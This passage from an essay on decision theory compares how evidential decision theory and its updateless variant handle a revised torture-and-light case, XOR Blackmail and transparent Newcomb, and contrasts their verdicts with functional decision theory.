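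They also change the case so that it no longer matters whether the thesis is true. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John can never have the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he learns that the dim light was red, which is an ordinary fact about the world. His probability of torture is 0.9 if he refuses and about 0.867 if he pays. The difference is small, but he spends at most $2, so EDT recommends paying if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

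This repair has a drawback that Isaacs and Levinstein don't discuss. Of the 2,000 prisoners who refuse, 1,000 see a dim red light, and 900 of those (90%) are awaiting torture. Of the 2,000 who pay, 1,090 see one, and 945 of those (about 87%) are awaiting torture. An evidentialist can therefore point out once again that, among people with the same evidence as John, those who pay do better. The revised version avoids the original's reliance on a disputed (if popular) view of self-locating belief, but it lets her give the same answer as in XOR Blackmail, which the original did not. Neither version needs a predictor, and in both John pays to corrupt his own evidence, which is hard to admire.

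### Applying EDT to policies

An evidentialist can also concede the point about the letter and keep most of her theory by adopting Demski's updateless EDT. She would then refuse, because this theory ranks policies from the standpoint she had before the letter came. John would refuse too, since his chance of torture is 50% under either policy and refusing is cheaper.

Even on this view, EDT in its usual form, which ranks acts by everything the agent knows when she chooses, gives the wrong advice in XOR Blackmail. But the idea that a choice should be good news survives. The fault the critics found may therefore lie in when EDT evaluates the evidence rather than in its reliance on evidence.

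The new theory also has an awkward result in the transparent Newcomb problem, where an agent who can see both the million and the $1,000 should, under the theory, leave the $1,000 behind. This violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle the philosopher William MacAskill defends, under which someone who is certain what each option pays should take the one that pays most. Many evidentialists would find that principle at least as obvious as the advice to refuse the blackmailer. If they accept the result anyway, their verdicts match FDT's in all three problems in the table of verdicts. The new theory still differs from FDT on Demski's smoking robots, because FDT gives the robots no reason to abstain when the hunter's list doesn't depend on what they decide.
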